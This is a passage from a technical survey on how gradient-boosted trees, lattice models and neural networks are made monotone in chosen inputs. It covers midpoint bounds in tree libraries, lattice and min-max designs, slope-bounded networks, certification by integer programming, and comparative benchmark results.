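This check alone does not guarantee monotonicity. For example, a tree that contributes to a credit-risk score must be non-decreasing in missed payments. Its first split is on whether the applicant has missed more than one payment. Those who have not go left, with an average value of −0.2, and the others go right, with an average of 0.3, which is the correct order.

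The left branch then splits on income, which has no constraint. The poorest fifth of its applicants get 0.4 and the rest get −0.35, so the branch still averages −0.2. The right branch is not split further and stays at 0.3. A poor applicant with one missed payment therefore scores 0.4, and missing another would reduce that to 0.3. The tree breaks the rule even though its only split on missed payments is in the right order.

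The standard solution is to bound the values of all leaves that later grow from each branch. After the first split, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the two values, (−0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.05. No leaf on the left may exceed 0.05, and no leaf on the right may fall below it. The poor applicants on the left now get 0.05 instead of 0.4, and a second missed payment raises their score to 0.3.

XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h*, a source file from one of the library's plugins, follows this procedure. Both new branches inherit their parent's bounds. If the split is on a constrained input, the midpoint of their values then becomes the upper bound for one branch and the lower bound for the other. Otherwise, the inherited bounds stay unchanged. The comments in scikit-learn's *test monotonic contraints* illustrate the same rule with branches whose values are 5 and 10. Their midpoint, 7.5, separates the values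 of all their descendants.

The bounds are sufficient for monotonicity. Two applicants who differ only in missed payments follow the same path down the tree unless a question about missed payments separates them. If one does, the applicant with fewer missed payments goes left, where every leaf is at or below the midpoint, and the other goes right, where every leaf is at or above it.

Bounds also affect which splits the algorithm makes, because a split must reduce the error by a minimum amount and the reduction depends on the values the bounds allow. In one of scikit-learn's tests, which uses five artificial data points, the best split has a gain of about 1,307, below the required 2,000. If a bound holds the value before the split at −10, instead of the −20.8 it would otherwise take, that value fits the group badly and splitting the group reduces the error more. The gain rises to about 2,430,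 so the algorithm makes the split.

### Looser bounds

Midpoint bounds are stricter than they need to be. In the credit example, the right branch is a single leaf at 0.3, so the poor applicants on the left could take any value up to 0.3 without breaking the rule. The cap of 0.05 moves them further from 0.4, the value that best fits the data. Later trees can make up some of the difference, which is one reason boosting works reasonably well even with crude bounds.

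In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) bound each branch by the value on the opposite side instead of the midpoint. The left branch would get a cap of 0.3, and the right branch a floor of −0.2. These ranges overlap, so the bounds can't stay fixed. If the left branch grows a leaf at 0.3, a later leaf on the right at 0.1 could conflict with it. After every split, the algorithm therefore climbs from the new leaves towards the root. At each split on a constrained input, it goes down the opposite branch and updates the bounds of any leaf that might now conflict.

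The proposed method has a fast version and a slow one, and an example with points on a square shows the difference. The output must not decrease from left to right, but it is unconstrained from top to bottom. The first split gives the left half 0.3 and the right half 0.6. The second divides the right half into a top part at 0.5 and a bottom part at 0.8. The third divides the left half in the same way, and the points at the bottom left have a true value of 0.7.

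| Method | Upper bound at the bottom left | Prediction there |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The fast version stores one upper and one lower bound for each leaf, so the whole left half has to stay below the lowest value on the right. The slow version stores separate bounds for different parts of a leaf. Moving right from the bottom left leads only to the bottom right, so 0.8 is the upper bound for the bottom left. With the slow version, the tree reaches the true value immediately.

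Auguste and colleagues also noticed a problem with the order in which trees choose their splits. The algorithm picks whichever split reduces the error most at that moment. But a split on a constrained input near the root puts bounds on almost every later leaf, and the immediate gain doesn't include that cost. Their remedy multiplies the gain of such splits by a penalty factor p that depends on the depth d (0 at the root) and on a setting γ:

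- p = 0 if γ ≥ d + 1
- p = 1 − γ/2^d if γ ≤ 1 and the first case does not apply
- p = 1 − 2^(γ − 1 − d) otherwise

With γ = 2, for example, the tree cannot split on a constrained input at its first two levels. The gain from such a split is multiplied by 1/2 at the third level and by 3/4 at the fourth.

They tested the methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year, with constraints on age, years of education and weekly hours. Compared with midpoint bounds, the best combination reduced the loss (the error measure used in training) by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the best point. The gain is small and comes from one dataset, with trees only five levels deep, but they expect larger trees to benefit more. The fast version took about as long as the midpoint method, while the slow one could take up to twice as long in extreme cases.

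### What the libraries offer

LightGBM has since adopted these ideas as options. Zhang's *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM* matches the fast version to the library's "intermediate" setting and the slow version to "advanced". The default is still "basic", which uses midpoints and has the strictest bounds of the three. According to the documentation, "basic" over-constrains predictions and both alternatives should improve results significantly, but it doesn't recommend either as the new default.

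| Library | How it enforces the constraint | Limits to know about |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Ordered splits with midpoint bounds | Trees may be unnecessarily shallow |
| LightGBM | Midpoint bounds by default, with two looser options | No constraints on categories, and no guarantee with linear leaves |
| CatBoost | Undocumented in its parameter reference | Numerical inputs only, and no GPU support |
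| scikit-learn | Ordered splits with midpoint bounds | No constraints with three or more classes |

A monotonicity constraint can make XGBoost's trees shallow. To save time, the library groups each input's values into bins and tests splits only at the boundaries between them. The constraint may rule out all of these splits, and then the branch stops growing. The documentation suggests using more bins.

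LightGBM's optional linear leaves replace the single value in each leaf with a small linear model. The library still enforces monotonicity when it chooses splits, but not when it fits these linear models, so a user who turns on both linear leaves and monotone constraints could get a model that breaks the constraints.

Monotone constraints on categorical features are limited because the values of such a feature, for example the purpose of a loan, have no natural order. According to Koklev, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all enforce the constraint by restricting splits while the tree grows. CatBoost's reference page specifies only that the resulting function is non-decreasing or non-increasing, not how this is achieved.

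Scikit-learn also sensibly does not allow monotonicity constraints on models with three or more classes. The probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others, so a class's score can rise without its probability rising.

When a tree predicts several outputs at once, a split may satisfy the monotonicity constraint for one output and violate it for another. XGBoost keeps such a split if it is useful overall. For each output that violates the constraint, it gives both branches the same value, calculated from their combined data and then adjusted to fit the inherited bounds. This is essentially the averaging step of isotonic regression, applied to two groups.

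### Lattices

Lattices achieve monotonicity without any of this bookkeeping. A lattice stores the model's output at each point on a grid and interpolates everywhere else. People used such tables long before machine learning, for instance to look up sines in the back of a textbook, and manufacturers use them to manage colour in printers. The smallest lattice for two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, has four entries. Let them be 0.1 at (0, 0), 0.4 at (1, 0), 0.3 at (0, 1) and 0.9 at (1, 1). The function is then

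f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.4x₁(1 − x₂) + 0.3(1 − x₁)x₂ + 0.9x₁x₂.

The four weights always add up to 1, and an entry gains weight as the point approaches its corner. At the centre every weight is a quarter, so the output is 1.7 / 4 = 0.425. The four corner values determine every other value in a lattice of this size, whereas monotonicity alone did not determine them in the scholarship example. Model A, the plain average, is the lattice with entries 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Model B is outside the class because it has jumps.

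The slope in the first input is

∂f/∂x₁ = (1 − x₂)(0.4 − 0.1) + x₂(0.9 − 0.3).

This is a weighted average of two differences, one along the bottom edge of the square and one along the top. If neither difference is negative, the slope can't be negative anywhere. If one of them is negative, the slope is negative along that edge. The same holds for the second input, so the lattice is non-decreasing in both inputs exactly when

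0.4 ≥ 0.1, 0.9 ≥ 0.3, 0.3 ≥ 0.1 and 0.9 ≥ 0.4.

Gupta and colleagues prove that a lattice with any number of inputs is monotone if and only if its entries never decrease from one neighbour to the next as an input increases. This exact condition is easy to see because a lattice stores outputs instead of coefficients. The two-input functions can also be written as polynomials, a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₁x₂. Requiring a₁, a₂ and a₃ to be non-negative makes these monotone, but it also excludes some monotone functions, such as the lattice with entries 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which has a₃ = −0.2.

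It also makes training easier. The output is a weighted sum of the table's entries, so with a standard loss function, finding the best entries is a convex problem with linear inequality constraints, which has no inferior local solutions. Other constraints can be added in the same way. For instance, keeping every entry between 0 and 1 keeps every prediction in that range.

Unlike an additive model, a lattice can represent interactions. In the example, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0.3 when x₂ is 0 and 0.6 when x₂ is 1. Gupta and colleagues penalize such interactions using the squared difference between parallel edges. The larger the penalty, the closer each cell of the lattice gets to a flat plane, which is additive. A modeller can use the penalty to discourage interactions that the data barely support.

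### Calibrators, ensembles and layers

With only two grid points for each input, the output changes linearly with any one input when the others are fixed. That is often unrealistic. A used car's value should never rise with the distance driven, but the first 50,000 kilometres may reduce it more than the next 50,000. A finer grid would allow for this, but it would multiply the size of the whole table.

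Gupta and colleagues instead pass each input through a calibrator, a one-dimensional curve made of straight segments, before the lattice. The calibrator might send 0 km to 0, 50,000 km to 0.5 and 200,000 km to 1, so a car with 125,000 km would enter the lattice at 0.75. If the calibrator never falls and the lattice never rises in that input, the predicted value never rises with distance driven. In one of their applications, which judges whether two listings describe the same business, the learned calibrator for the distance between the listings was shaped like a logarithm.

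Calibrators can also handle categorical inputs by learning a position on the grid for each category. In the business example, a calibrator might place the United States at 0, the Netherlands at 0.9, Germany at 1 and Canada at 2, so the model would treat Dutch and German listings nearly the same. A calibrator can also learn a position for missing values. However, training the calibrators and the lattice together makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm may not find the best solution.

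The main obstacle for lattices is their size. With two grid points for each of D inputs, the table has 2^D entries. Making the lattice monotone in one input takes one inequality for each of the 2^(D−1) pairs of neighbouring entries along that input, so making it monotone in every input takes D × 2^(D−1) inequalities.

| Inputs | Table entries | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 |
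| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

Gupta and colleagues keep prediction from becoming the bottleneck by using a faster form of interpolation, which needs only D + 1 of the table's entries and takes two microseconds with 20 inputs. The same inequalities guarantee monotonicity, though the predictions differ a little from those of the full formula. At the centre of the two-by-two example, the faster form averages the entries at (0, 0) and (1, 1) to give 0.5, while the full formula gives 0.425. Their case studies have at most 16 inputs, but some use hundreds of millions of training examples, far more than the earlier work they survey.

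For larger problems, modellers add together many small lattices. With 16 inputs, eight lattices of four inputs each have 128 entries and 256 inequalities in total, while a single lattice over all the inputs would have 65,536 and 524,288. If every small lattice is non-decreasing in the constrained inputs, so is their sum. But two inputs can interact only if they share a lattice, so the modeller or an algorithm has to decide which inputs to group. The conditions are also sufficient but no longer necessary, since a sum can be monotone even when one of its parts is not. The same is true of pair terms in an additive model.

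Deep lattice networks arrange the pieces in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Narayan, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* that the layers can be lattices, calibrators or linear functions. If each layer is non-decreasing in its inputs, raising an input to the network can never lower the final output. An unconstrained input can go through an unrestricted network first and join the others later. With enough parameters, these networks can approximate any bounded function that is monotone in the chosen inputs.

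Narayan and colleagues use lattice networks for a problem in which the constrained input is a chosen percentage rather than a measurement. For example, a delivery service may want to tell customers that a parcel has a 90% chance of arriving within some number of minutes. Models that estimate such times for several percentages can give inconsistent estimates, such as 38 minutes for a 90% chance and 40 minutes for an 80% chance. Making the percentage an input and requiring the predicted time to be non-decreasing in it prevents this. On one simulated problem, an ordinary neural network had a violation rate of 38%. The constrained lattice network had no violations on that problem or any of the other three, and its structure guarantees that none can occur.

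## How are neural networks made monotone?

A modeller can make a lattice monotone by keeping its table entries in order, but an ordinary neural network has no such table. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), applies a fixed function (the activation) and passes the result to the next layer. Thousands of paths can connect an input to the final output, and increasing the input can raise the output along some and lower it along others.

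Archer and Wang's 1993 method makes a network monotone by constraining the signs of its weights. If all the weights are non-negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer, so it cannot lower any of that layer's outputs. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so raising the input cannot lower the final output. For an input that should lower the output, the modeller makes its first-layer weights non-positive instead. An unconstrained input can have first-layer weights of either sign, as long as all later weights are non-negative.

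Training can normally make weights negative. One way to keep them nonnegative is to train an unrestricted number v and use |v| or v² as the weight. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) describes another way, which is to reset any negative weight to zero, or to a small random number, after each training step.

### Why ReLU units give only convex functions

Most modern networks use the ReLU activation, max(z, 0), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore convex, however many layers it has.

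That rules out a function as simple as min(x, 1), which rises to 1 and then stays flat. At 0, 1 and 2 its values are 0, 1 and 1. A convex function's value at 1 cannot exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2. If a convex function comes within e of min(x, 1) at all three points, then

1 − e ≤ (0 + e + 1 + e) / 2 = 0.5 + e,

so e is at least 0.25. A million more units would not reduce this error.

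The restriction matters in practice because it excludes functions with diminishing returns. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of log(1 + x), for which such a network's best fit is close to a straight line.

Older activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, avoid the problem because they bend both ways. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of k inputs on a closed, bounded region, using at most k hidden layers (the layers before the output). In 2022 Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough for any number of inputs if each unit is an on-off switch.

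These networks are hard to train because training relies on gradients, and a sigmoid's gradient is almost zero at both ends. Bounded activations also keep the network's output within fixed limits, so the output flattens out beyond the training data even if the true trend continues.

### Min-max networks

Sill's monotonic network, which did well on the bond ratings, computes several groups of planes. Each plane is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with weights of the required signs. The network takes the highest value in each group and outputs the lowest of these. Maximum and minimum both preserve order, so the result is monotone. The network can represent min(x, 1) with two groups of one plane each, where one plane is x and the other is the constant 1.

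Sill proved that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as desired. A simple construction shows why. Let m be a non-decreasing function of D inputs whose slope in each input is at most L. For any point p, form a group from the constant m(p) and, for each input i, the plane

m(p) + D × L × (x_i − p_i).

At p, the highest of these is m(p), and elsewhere the group's maximum is never below m. If no input exceeds its value at p, then m(x) ≤ m(p) because m is monotone. If some inputs do, the steepest-rising plane rises at least as much as m can. The minimum over many such groups therefore equals m at every chosen point and lies slightly above it in between. Placing the points closer together shrinks the gap, but a grid with ten points per input would need a million groups for six inputs.

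In practice, training tends to stall. Only one plane determines the output for each case, so each training example adjusts only that plane. Igel's *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2023) replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations, so that each example can adjust all the planes. With this change, the old design has become one of the strongest monotone networks in recent tests.

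### Activations that bend both ways

ReLU is flat and then rises, while its point reflection, −ReLU(−z) = min(z, 0), rises and then goes flat. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, use both in every layer, together with a bounded activation made from pieces of the two. In the ReLU version, the bounded activation equals z between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. None of the three activations decreases, so non-negative weights still guarantee monotonicity. A single reflected unit can now produce min(x, 1), which equals min(x − 1, 0) + 1.

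They illustrate the difference by fitting x³ between −1 and 1, which bends downward on the left and upward on the right. Going from 2 units to 32 hardly improves the fit with non-negative weights and ReLU alone, but with the mixed activations the fit improves steadily as units are added.

Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that their networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed, bounded region. The proof uses the bounded activation to apply the earlier result for sigmoids, so the number of layers in its construction grows with the number of inputs. The method adds no parameters to an ordinary network, but the modeller has to decide how many units get each activation. This choice can be useful, because a network whose units all use the reflected activation is concave as well as monotone. Each equal increase in an input then adds no more to the output than the one before.

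### Four layers are enough

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) shows that the bounded activation is unnecessary. It proves that four layers with non-negative weights can fit any monotone function at any finite set of points if the activations level off on alternating sides. Alternating ReLU, which levels off on the left, with its reflection, which levels off on the right, meets this condition.

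The proof builds the network one layer at a time. Suppose three cases should have outputs of 2, 5 and 9. Because the target is monotone, a case with a higher output must exceed any case with a lower output in at least one input. A first-layer unit can therefore separate the two cases by checking whether a weighted sum of inputs passes a threshold. The second layer combines these checks into one region for each case, which contains that case but none with a higher output. From these regions, the third layer identifies which points belong at or above each output level. The last layer starts at 2, adds 3 for points at or above the second level, and adds another 4 for those at or above the third. These increments are non-negative, as the weights must be.

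A ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative can only be convex, but they also show that one whose weights are all non-positive can approximate any monotone function if it has four layers. Each layer reverses the direction of the effect, so with an even number of layers the reversals cancel and the output still rises with the inputs. The reversals also turn every second ReLU into its concave reflection. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two weights of −1 and equals min(x, 1).

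Such a network can be hard to start training. If the inputs are positive and the biases are zero, non-positive weights make every total in the first layer zero or negative. Every ReLU then outputs zero, and training has no slope to follow. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer whose weights can have either sign:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

Here σ is the activation, W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying by a negative weight turns any fall into a rise. Every weight therefore makes a non-decreasing contribution, and its sign determines only which way that contribution bends. Training sets the signs, so the modeller no longer has to assign activations to units. Whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, can also work remains an open question.

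### Controlling the slope

Two other designs keep slopes from going negative without restricting the signs of the weights.

Wehenkel and Louppe's method from 2019, as Tan summarises it, integrates a function that is always positive. In its simplest form,

f(x) = b + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt,

where the neural network g replaces the exponential used in some monotone splines. The slope of f at x is g(x). To approximate min(x, 1), g would be about 1 when t is below 1 and nearly 0 above. An unrestricted network can approximate any continuous positive slope on a bounded range, so f can approximate any smooth increasing function.

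The integral usually has no exact formula, so a computer must evaluate g at many points for every prediction. The guarantee is only as exact as the numerical integration. Other inputs can enter through g and b, but the formula constrains only the input it integrates over. For example, if g = e^(−z), where z is a second input, then f = b + xe^(−z), which rises with x but falls with z when x is positive. Constraining several inputs requires further monotone layers to combine the integrals.

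The alternative is to limit how steep a network can be, and then add enough slope to cancel any fall. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ. They then add λx_j for each constrained input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ x_j.

The slope of f in a constrained input x_j is ∂g/∂x_j + λ. Since ∂g/∂x_j is between −λ and λ, this slope is between 0 and 2λ. With λ = 0.5, the network can produce min(x, 1) by learning a g with slope 0.5 up to x = 1 and −0.5 afterwards.

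To keep g within its limits, Nolte and colleagues scale down the weights of each layer whenever they become too large. The limits also have to apply to each input separately. Suppose λ = 1 and f should be flat in two constrained inputs at once, so g needs a slope of −1 in both. A limit based on ordinary straight-line distance would require the squares of the two slopes to sum to at most 1. The lowest equal slopes would then be about −0.71, so f would still rise with a slope of about 0.29 in each input. Measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs avoids this problem.

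The ReLU activation has zero slope for negative inputs, and a slope-limited ReLU network with λ = 1 cannot represent |x|. Nolte and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values, for example turning (3, 1) into (1, 3). Sorting rearranges values without shrinking the differences between them. With suitable limits on the weights, the network can approximate any monotone function whose slopes are at most 2λ. The modeller must choose λ, and too small a value excludes steep effects.

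The LHCb particle physics experiment at CERN was using this design in 2022 to decide in real time which proton collisions to keep. Collisions occur 40 million times per second, too often to store them all. The particles of interest typically travel about a centimetre before decaying, and their decay products have a lot of sideways momentum. Some faulty measurements also have extreme values, and these are labelled as uninteresting in the simulated training data. The physicists didn't want the classifier to learn from these examples that it should discard outliers, since an outlier might be evidence of new physics. Monotonicity keeps the classifier's score from falling as distance or momentum rises, and the slope limit keeps small measurement errors from changing the score much.

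### Designs from 2026

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks place a learnable curve on each connection instead of a single weight, and each unit adds up the curves that reach it. Part of their appeal is that a person can plot every curve. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, June 2026) makes such networks monotone by ensuring that every curve rises. Each curve is a spline, a weighted sum of small bumps, and it increases if the weights do. The first weight can be any number, and each later one is the previous weight plus e^ω, where ω can also be any number. For example, starting at 0 with ω values of 0 and −1 gives weights of 0, 1 and 1.37. Because e^ω is always positive, the weights increase whatever values of ω training produces. The paper reports that MonoKAN, an earlier monotone version, guaranteed monotonicity only for some parameter values and needed a special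 training procedure.

They tested the design on random polynomials with positive coefficients, scaled to keep outputs between 0 and 1. With six inputs, an unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold network had a median squared error of 16,063, compared with 0.05 for the monotone one and 0.02 for Igel's smooth min-max network. This is an unusually clear case of a constraint preventing overfitting, although the unconstrained result is so bad that almost any sensible restriction might have helped.

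Krasnov and colleagues also prove that if a smooth network turns each case into a short list of N numbers, and these lists form separate ball-shaped clusters, then a monotone network can reproduce the same grouping with at most 2N outputs. Any smooth function on a bounded range is the difference between two increasing functions. For example, x − x² is the difference between x and x², which both increase between 0 and 1. A monotone network can output the two increasing functions separately, so it needs one extra output for each original output that was not already monotone.

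In November 2026, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour introduced max-monotone networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. These networks extend Sill's design by passing the highest plane in each group through a small increasing network before taking the minimum across groups. They also add a group that uses only the largest input. They can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on inputs between 0 and 1.

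They use such a network to prove that a physical system, such as a road network, never enters an unsafe state. The proof requires a score that starts low, is high in every unsafe state, and never crosses a threshold as the system evolves. If the score is monotone, they can check that it stays below the threshold throughout a box of states by calculating it once, at the corner where every input is highest. For a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, certification took 787 seconds and 13,666 simulator queries. Of the two earlier methods they compared, one did not finish within 12 hours and the other ran out of memory. The method applies directly only to monotone systems whose unsafe states remain unsafe when any variable rises. Training can also fail to find a valid score.

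Tan's model, from October 2026, handles sequences, for instance how much of a credit limit a borrower used each month. After month t, it keeps two numbers:

e_t = αe_{t−1} + g₁(x_t) and m_t = max(m_{t−1}, g₂(x_t)).

The first, e, is a running total in which older months count for less, and the second, m, is the highest level so far. The functions g₁ and g₂ are non-decreasing, α lies between 0 and 1, and the score is an increasing function of the final e and m. For example, if α is 0.5, g₁ and g₂ leave their inputs unchanged, and usage is 10, 40 and 20, then e goes from 10 to 45 to 42.5, while m goes from 10 to 40 and stays at 40. Raising any month's usage cannot lower e or m, so it cannot lower the score. The guarantee also holds under dropout, which randomly sets weights to zero to estimate uncertainty, because the remaining weights are unchanged and zero is non-negative.

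Lenders can already compute monotone summaries by hand, such as average and maximum usage, and feed them into monotone boosted trees. The whole pipeline is then monotone, so Tan rightly argues that a new network should have to beat that pipeline rather than an unconstrained model. In tests on synthetic data, learning the summaries improved the AUC by up to 0.019 over a fixed set that lacked the right rate of decay. The difference in AUC from the strongest hand-built alternative was never more than 0.004. The model could reproduce weighted running totals almost perfectly, but not the longest run of high months or a statistic that depends only on early months. Adding the missing statistic as another monotone input fixed each failure.

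### Penalties

All the designs so far restrict which functions a network can represent. The alternative is to train an ordinary network and discourage, check for or repair violations of monotonicity.

The usual penalty measures how far slopes fall below zero. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, minimise

prediction error + μ × average of Σ max(0, −∂f/∂x_j)²,

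where the sum runs over the constrained inputs and μ sets the strength of the penalty. They estimate the average from 1,024 random points, and draw new ones at every training step. The penalty works with any architecture, but it guarantees nothing between the sampled points.

Plotting the model may not reveal a violation either. For example, if the score is x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, its graph against either input is a rising straight line when the other input is held at 0. But raising both inputs from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 0 to −1. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of violation in a penalised network trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. For one defendant, all four graphs for the constrained inputs looked monotone, but changing those inputs together moved the score the wrong way.

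### Certification by integer programming

Liu and colleagues therefore check the whole input range after training. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given case, and the slope of a two-layer network depends only on which units are on. Consider

f(x) = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The slope of f is 0 below x = 0, 2 between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1, so f is monotone despite its negative weight. Checking only the signs of the weights would reject f, and so would checking every on-off combination of the units, because the second unit on its own would give a slope of −1. That combination never occurs, since the second unit is on only when x is above 1, where the first unit is also on.

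A certificate must account for which combinations of switch settings are possible. Liu and colleagues represent each switch as a 0-or-1 variable and tie it to the inputs with linear inequalities. An integer programming solver then finds the lowest slope that any allowed input can produce. If that slope is not negative, the network is certified. Otherwise, they multiply μ by ten, train again and repeat the check.

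Each additional unit doubles the number of on-off combinations. Checking a network with 100 units in its first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer, but an exact answer is impractical with around 1,000 units. The solver may not need an exact answer, because it can stop once it has proved that the slope is never negative. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check layers in pairs. The network is monotone if every pair is, but this check can reject a network that is monotone even though some of its pairs are not. A certificate covers only the input range that the modeller specified.

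### Counterexamples and envelopes

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a solver to correct predictions one at a time. Suppose a network predicts these house prices, in thousands of dollars:

| Rooms | Network | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | 240 |
| 4 | 240 | 250 | 240 |
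| 5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The upper envelope replaces each prediction with the highest prediction among otherwise identical houses with the same number of rooms or fewer. Adding a room can only enlarge the set of houses compared, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope uses the lowest prediction among otherwise identical houses with at least as many rooms. If several inputs are constrained, the solver has to search over all of them together, because combining separate searches can produce an envelope that is not monotone.

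This guarantees monotonicity for any ReLU network over the chosen input range, without changing the network. But the solver has to run for every prediction, which added a few seconds in tests on a dataset of cars' fuel economy (Auto MPG), and more for larger networks. Searching the entire network for its worst violation took far longer, at 48 minutes for a single input.

Sivaraman and colleagues also use violations as training data. For each training case, the solver finds the worst violations involving it. In regression problems, the algorithm labels these new points and the original case with the average of their predictions, then retrains the network. This reduced the number of violations on test data by 62% on average but usually did not eliminate them, so the envelope is still needed for a guarantee. Using both retraining and the envelope lowered the squared error on the fuel economy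 data from 9.33 to 8.81. As many as half the cases in that dataset had violations under the best ordinary network.

### Reshaping finished predictions

*Prediction Rule Reshaping* (Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) applies isotonic regression to the predictions of a trained model. To reshape the prediction for one house, the method replaces its number of rooms with each room count in the dataset and records the model's predictions. Isotonic regression then finds the closest sequence of predictions in the required order. In the example above, it would give houses with three and four rooms a price of 245, midway between the two envelopes. If several inputs are constrained, each has its own sequence, and all the sequences must give the same prediction for the actual house.

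The method works with any model and needs no solver, but it guarantees the order only at the points it uses. It can also require many predictions. With 10,000 cases, each case has 10,000 variants, so every constrained input requires 100 million predictions. Bonakdarpour and colleagues report that reshaping did not reduce accuracy on their four datasets.

A separate method applies to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It adjusts the values of each tree's leaves until they are in order. Since every input falls in some leaf, this makes the forest monotone everywhere.

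### Test results

Sartor and colleagues compared monotone methods on several public datasets, including COMPAS, loan defaults and Auto MPG. The last row of the table comes from tests by Krasnov and colleagues. Scores for pre-2025 methods are mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Year | COMPAS accuracy | Loan default accuracy | Auto MPG squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 1993 | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 |
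| Min-max network | 1997 | 67.8% | 64.9% | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 2017 | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 |
| Certified network | 2020 | 68.8% | 65.2% | – |
| Mixed activations | 2022 | 69.2% | 65.3% | 8.37 |
| Slope-bounded network | 2023 | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.58 |
| Weights of either sign | 2025 | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 |
| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network | 2026 | 69.6% | 65.5% | 6.7 |

The newest methods have the best scores, but most of the differences are tiny. The COMPAS test set that Liu and colleagues used had 1,235 people, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be two or three people. The differences on Auto MPG are larger, but so is the uncertainty. Krasnov and colleagues report a score of 6.7 with a margin of 4.2, and MonoKAN scored 6.2. Several of the older scores are identical to those that Liu and colleagues or Sivaraman and colleagues published in 2020, so they probably don't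 come from new runs under the same conditions.

The plain 1993 design does better than its reputation suggests. Liu and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 67.3% for it on COMPAS, but they used the same structure as for their own ReLU networks, which would have restricted it to convex functions. Sartor and colleagues got 69.3% with sigmoids. Part of the apparent progress since 2020 may come from giving the old method a suitable activation.

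### Choosing a method, and reading the result

| Method | Where monotonicity holds | What it can represent | Main cost | What a person can read from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | Everywhere | Convex functions only | Almost none | Direction and convexity |
| Min-max network | Everywhere | Any monotone function with bounded slopes | Difficult training, unless smoothed | The plane behind each prediction |
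| Mixed activations, or weights of either sign | Everywhere | Any continuous monotone function | Very little | Direction only |
| Integral of a positive network | Everywhere, up to numerical error | Any smooth increasing function of one input | Many evaluations per prediction | The slope, as a graph |
| Slope-bounded network | Everywhere | Monotone functions with slopes up to 2λ | Very little | The largest possible effect of a change |
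| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Everywhere | Layers of increasing curves | Somewhat more parameters | A curve for every connection |
| Penalty | Nowhere for certain | Anything the network can | Slope calculations in training | Nothing reliable |
| Certified network | Throughout the checked range | Monotone ReLU networks small enough to check | Repeated training and solving | Direction only |
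| Envelope | Throughout the chosen range | A corrected version of any ReLU network | Seconds per prediction | The case that set the prediction |
| Reshaping | At the chosen points | Corrected predictions from any model | Many extra predictions | The order of those points |

For most tabular problems, a network that is monotone by construction is the simplest choice. Certification and envelopes are more useful when someone already has an ordinary ReLU network and wants to keep its architecture.

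None of these guarantees makes the weights interpretable. In the 2025 design by Sartor and colleagues, the sign of a weight only controls the direction of the bend, so a reader who treated a negative weight like a negative coefficient in a linear model would wrongly conclude that the input lowers the output. In a slope-bounded network, the λ in the term λx_j looks like a linear coefficient, but it is the same for every constrained input, so it doesn't show which one matters most. One of the certified networks that Liu and colleagues examined had 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output, and 42,972 of them had a negative product of weights. The network is monotone only because the negative effects never outweigh the positive ones, which a reader could not tell by looking at the weights.

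Krasnov and colleagues' curves are easier to look at, but a network with 13 inputs, eight hidden units and one output has 112 of them, and the eight that lead to the output describe hidden units that may not mean anything to a reader. Tan's model has only a rate of decay, two curves and a function of two numbers that a person can plot as a surface. It is readable mainly because Tan decided in advance that the score could depend on a borrower's history only through a running total and a peak.

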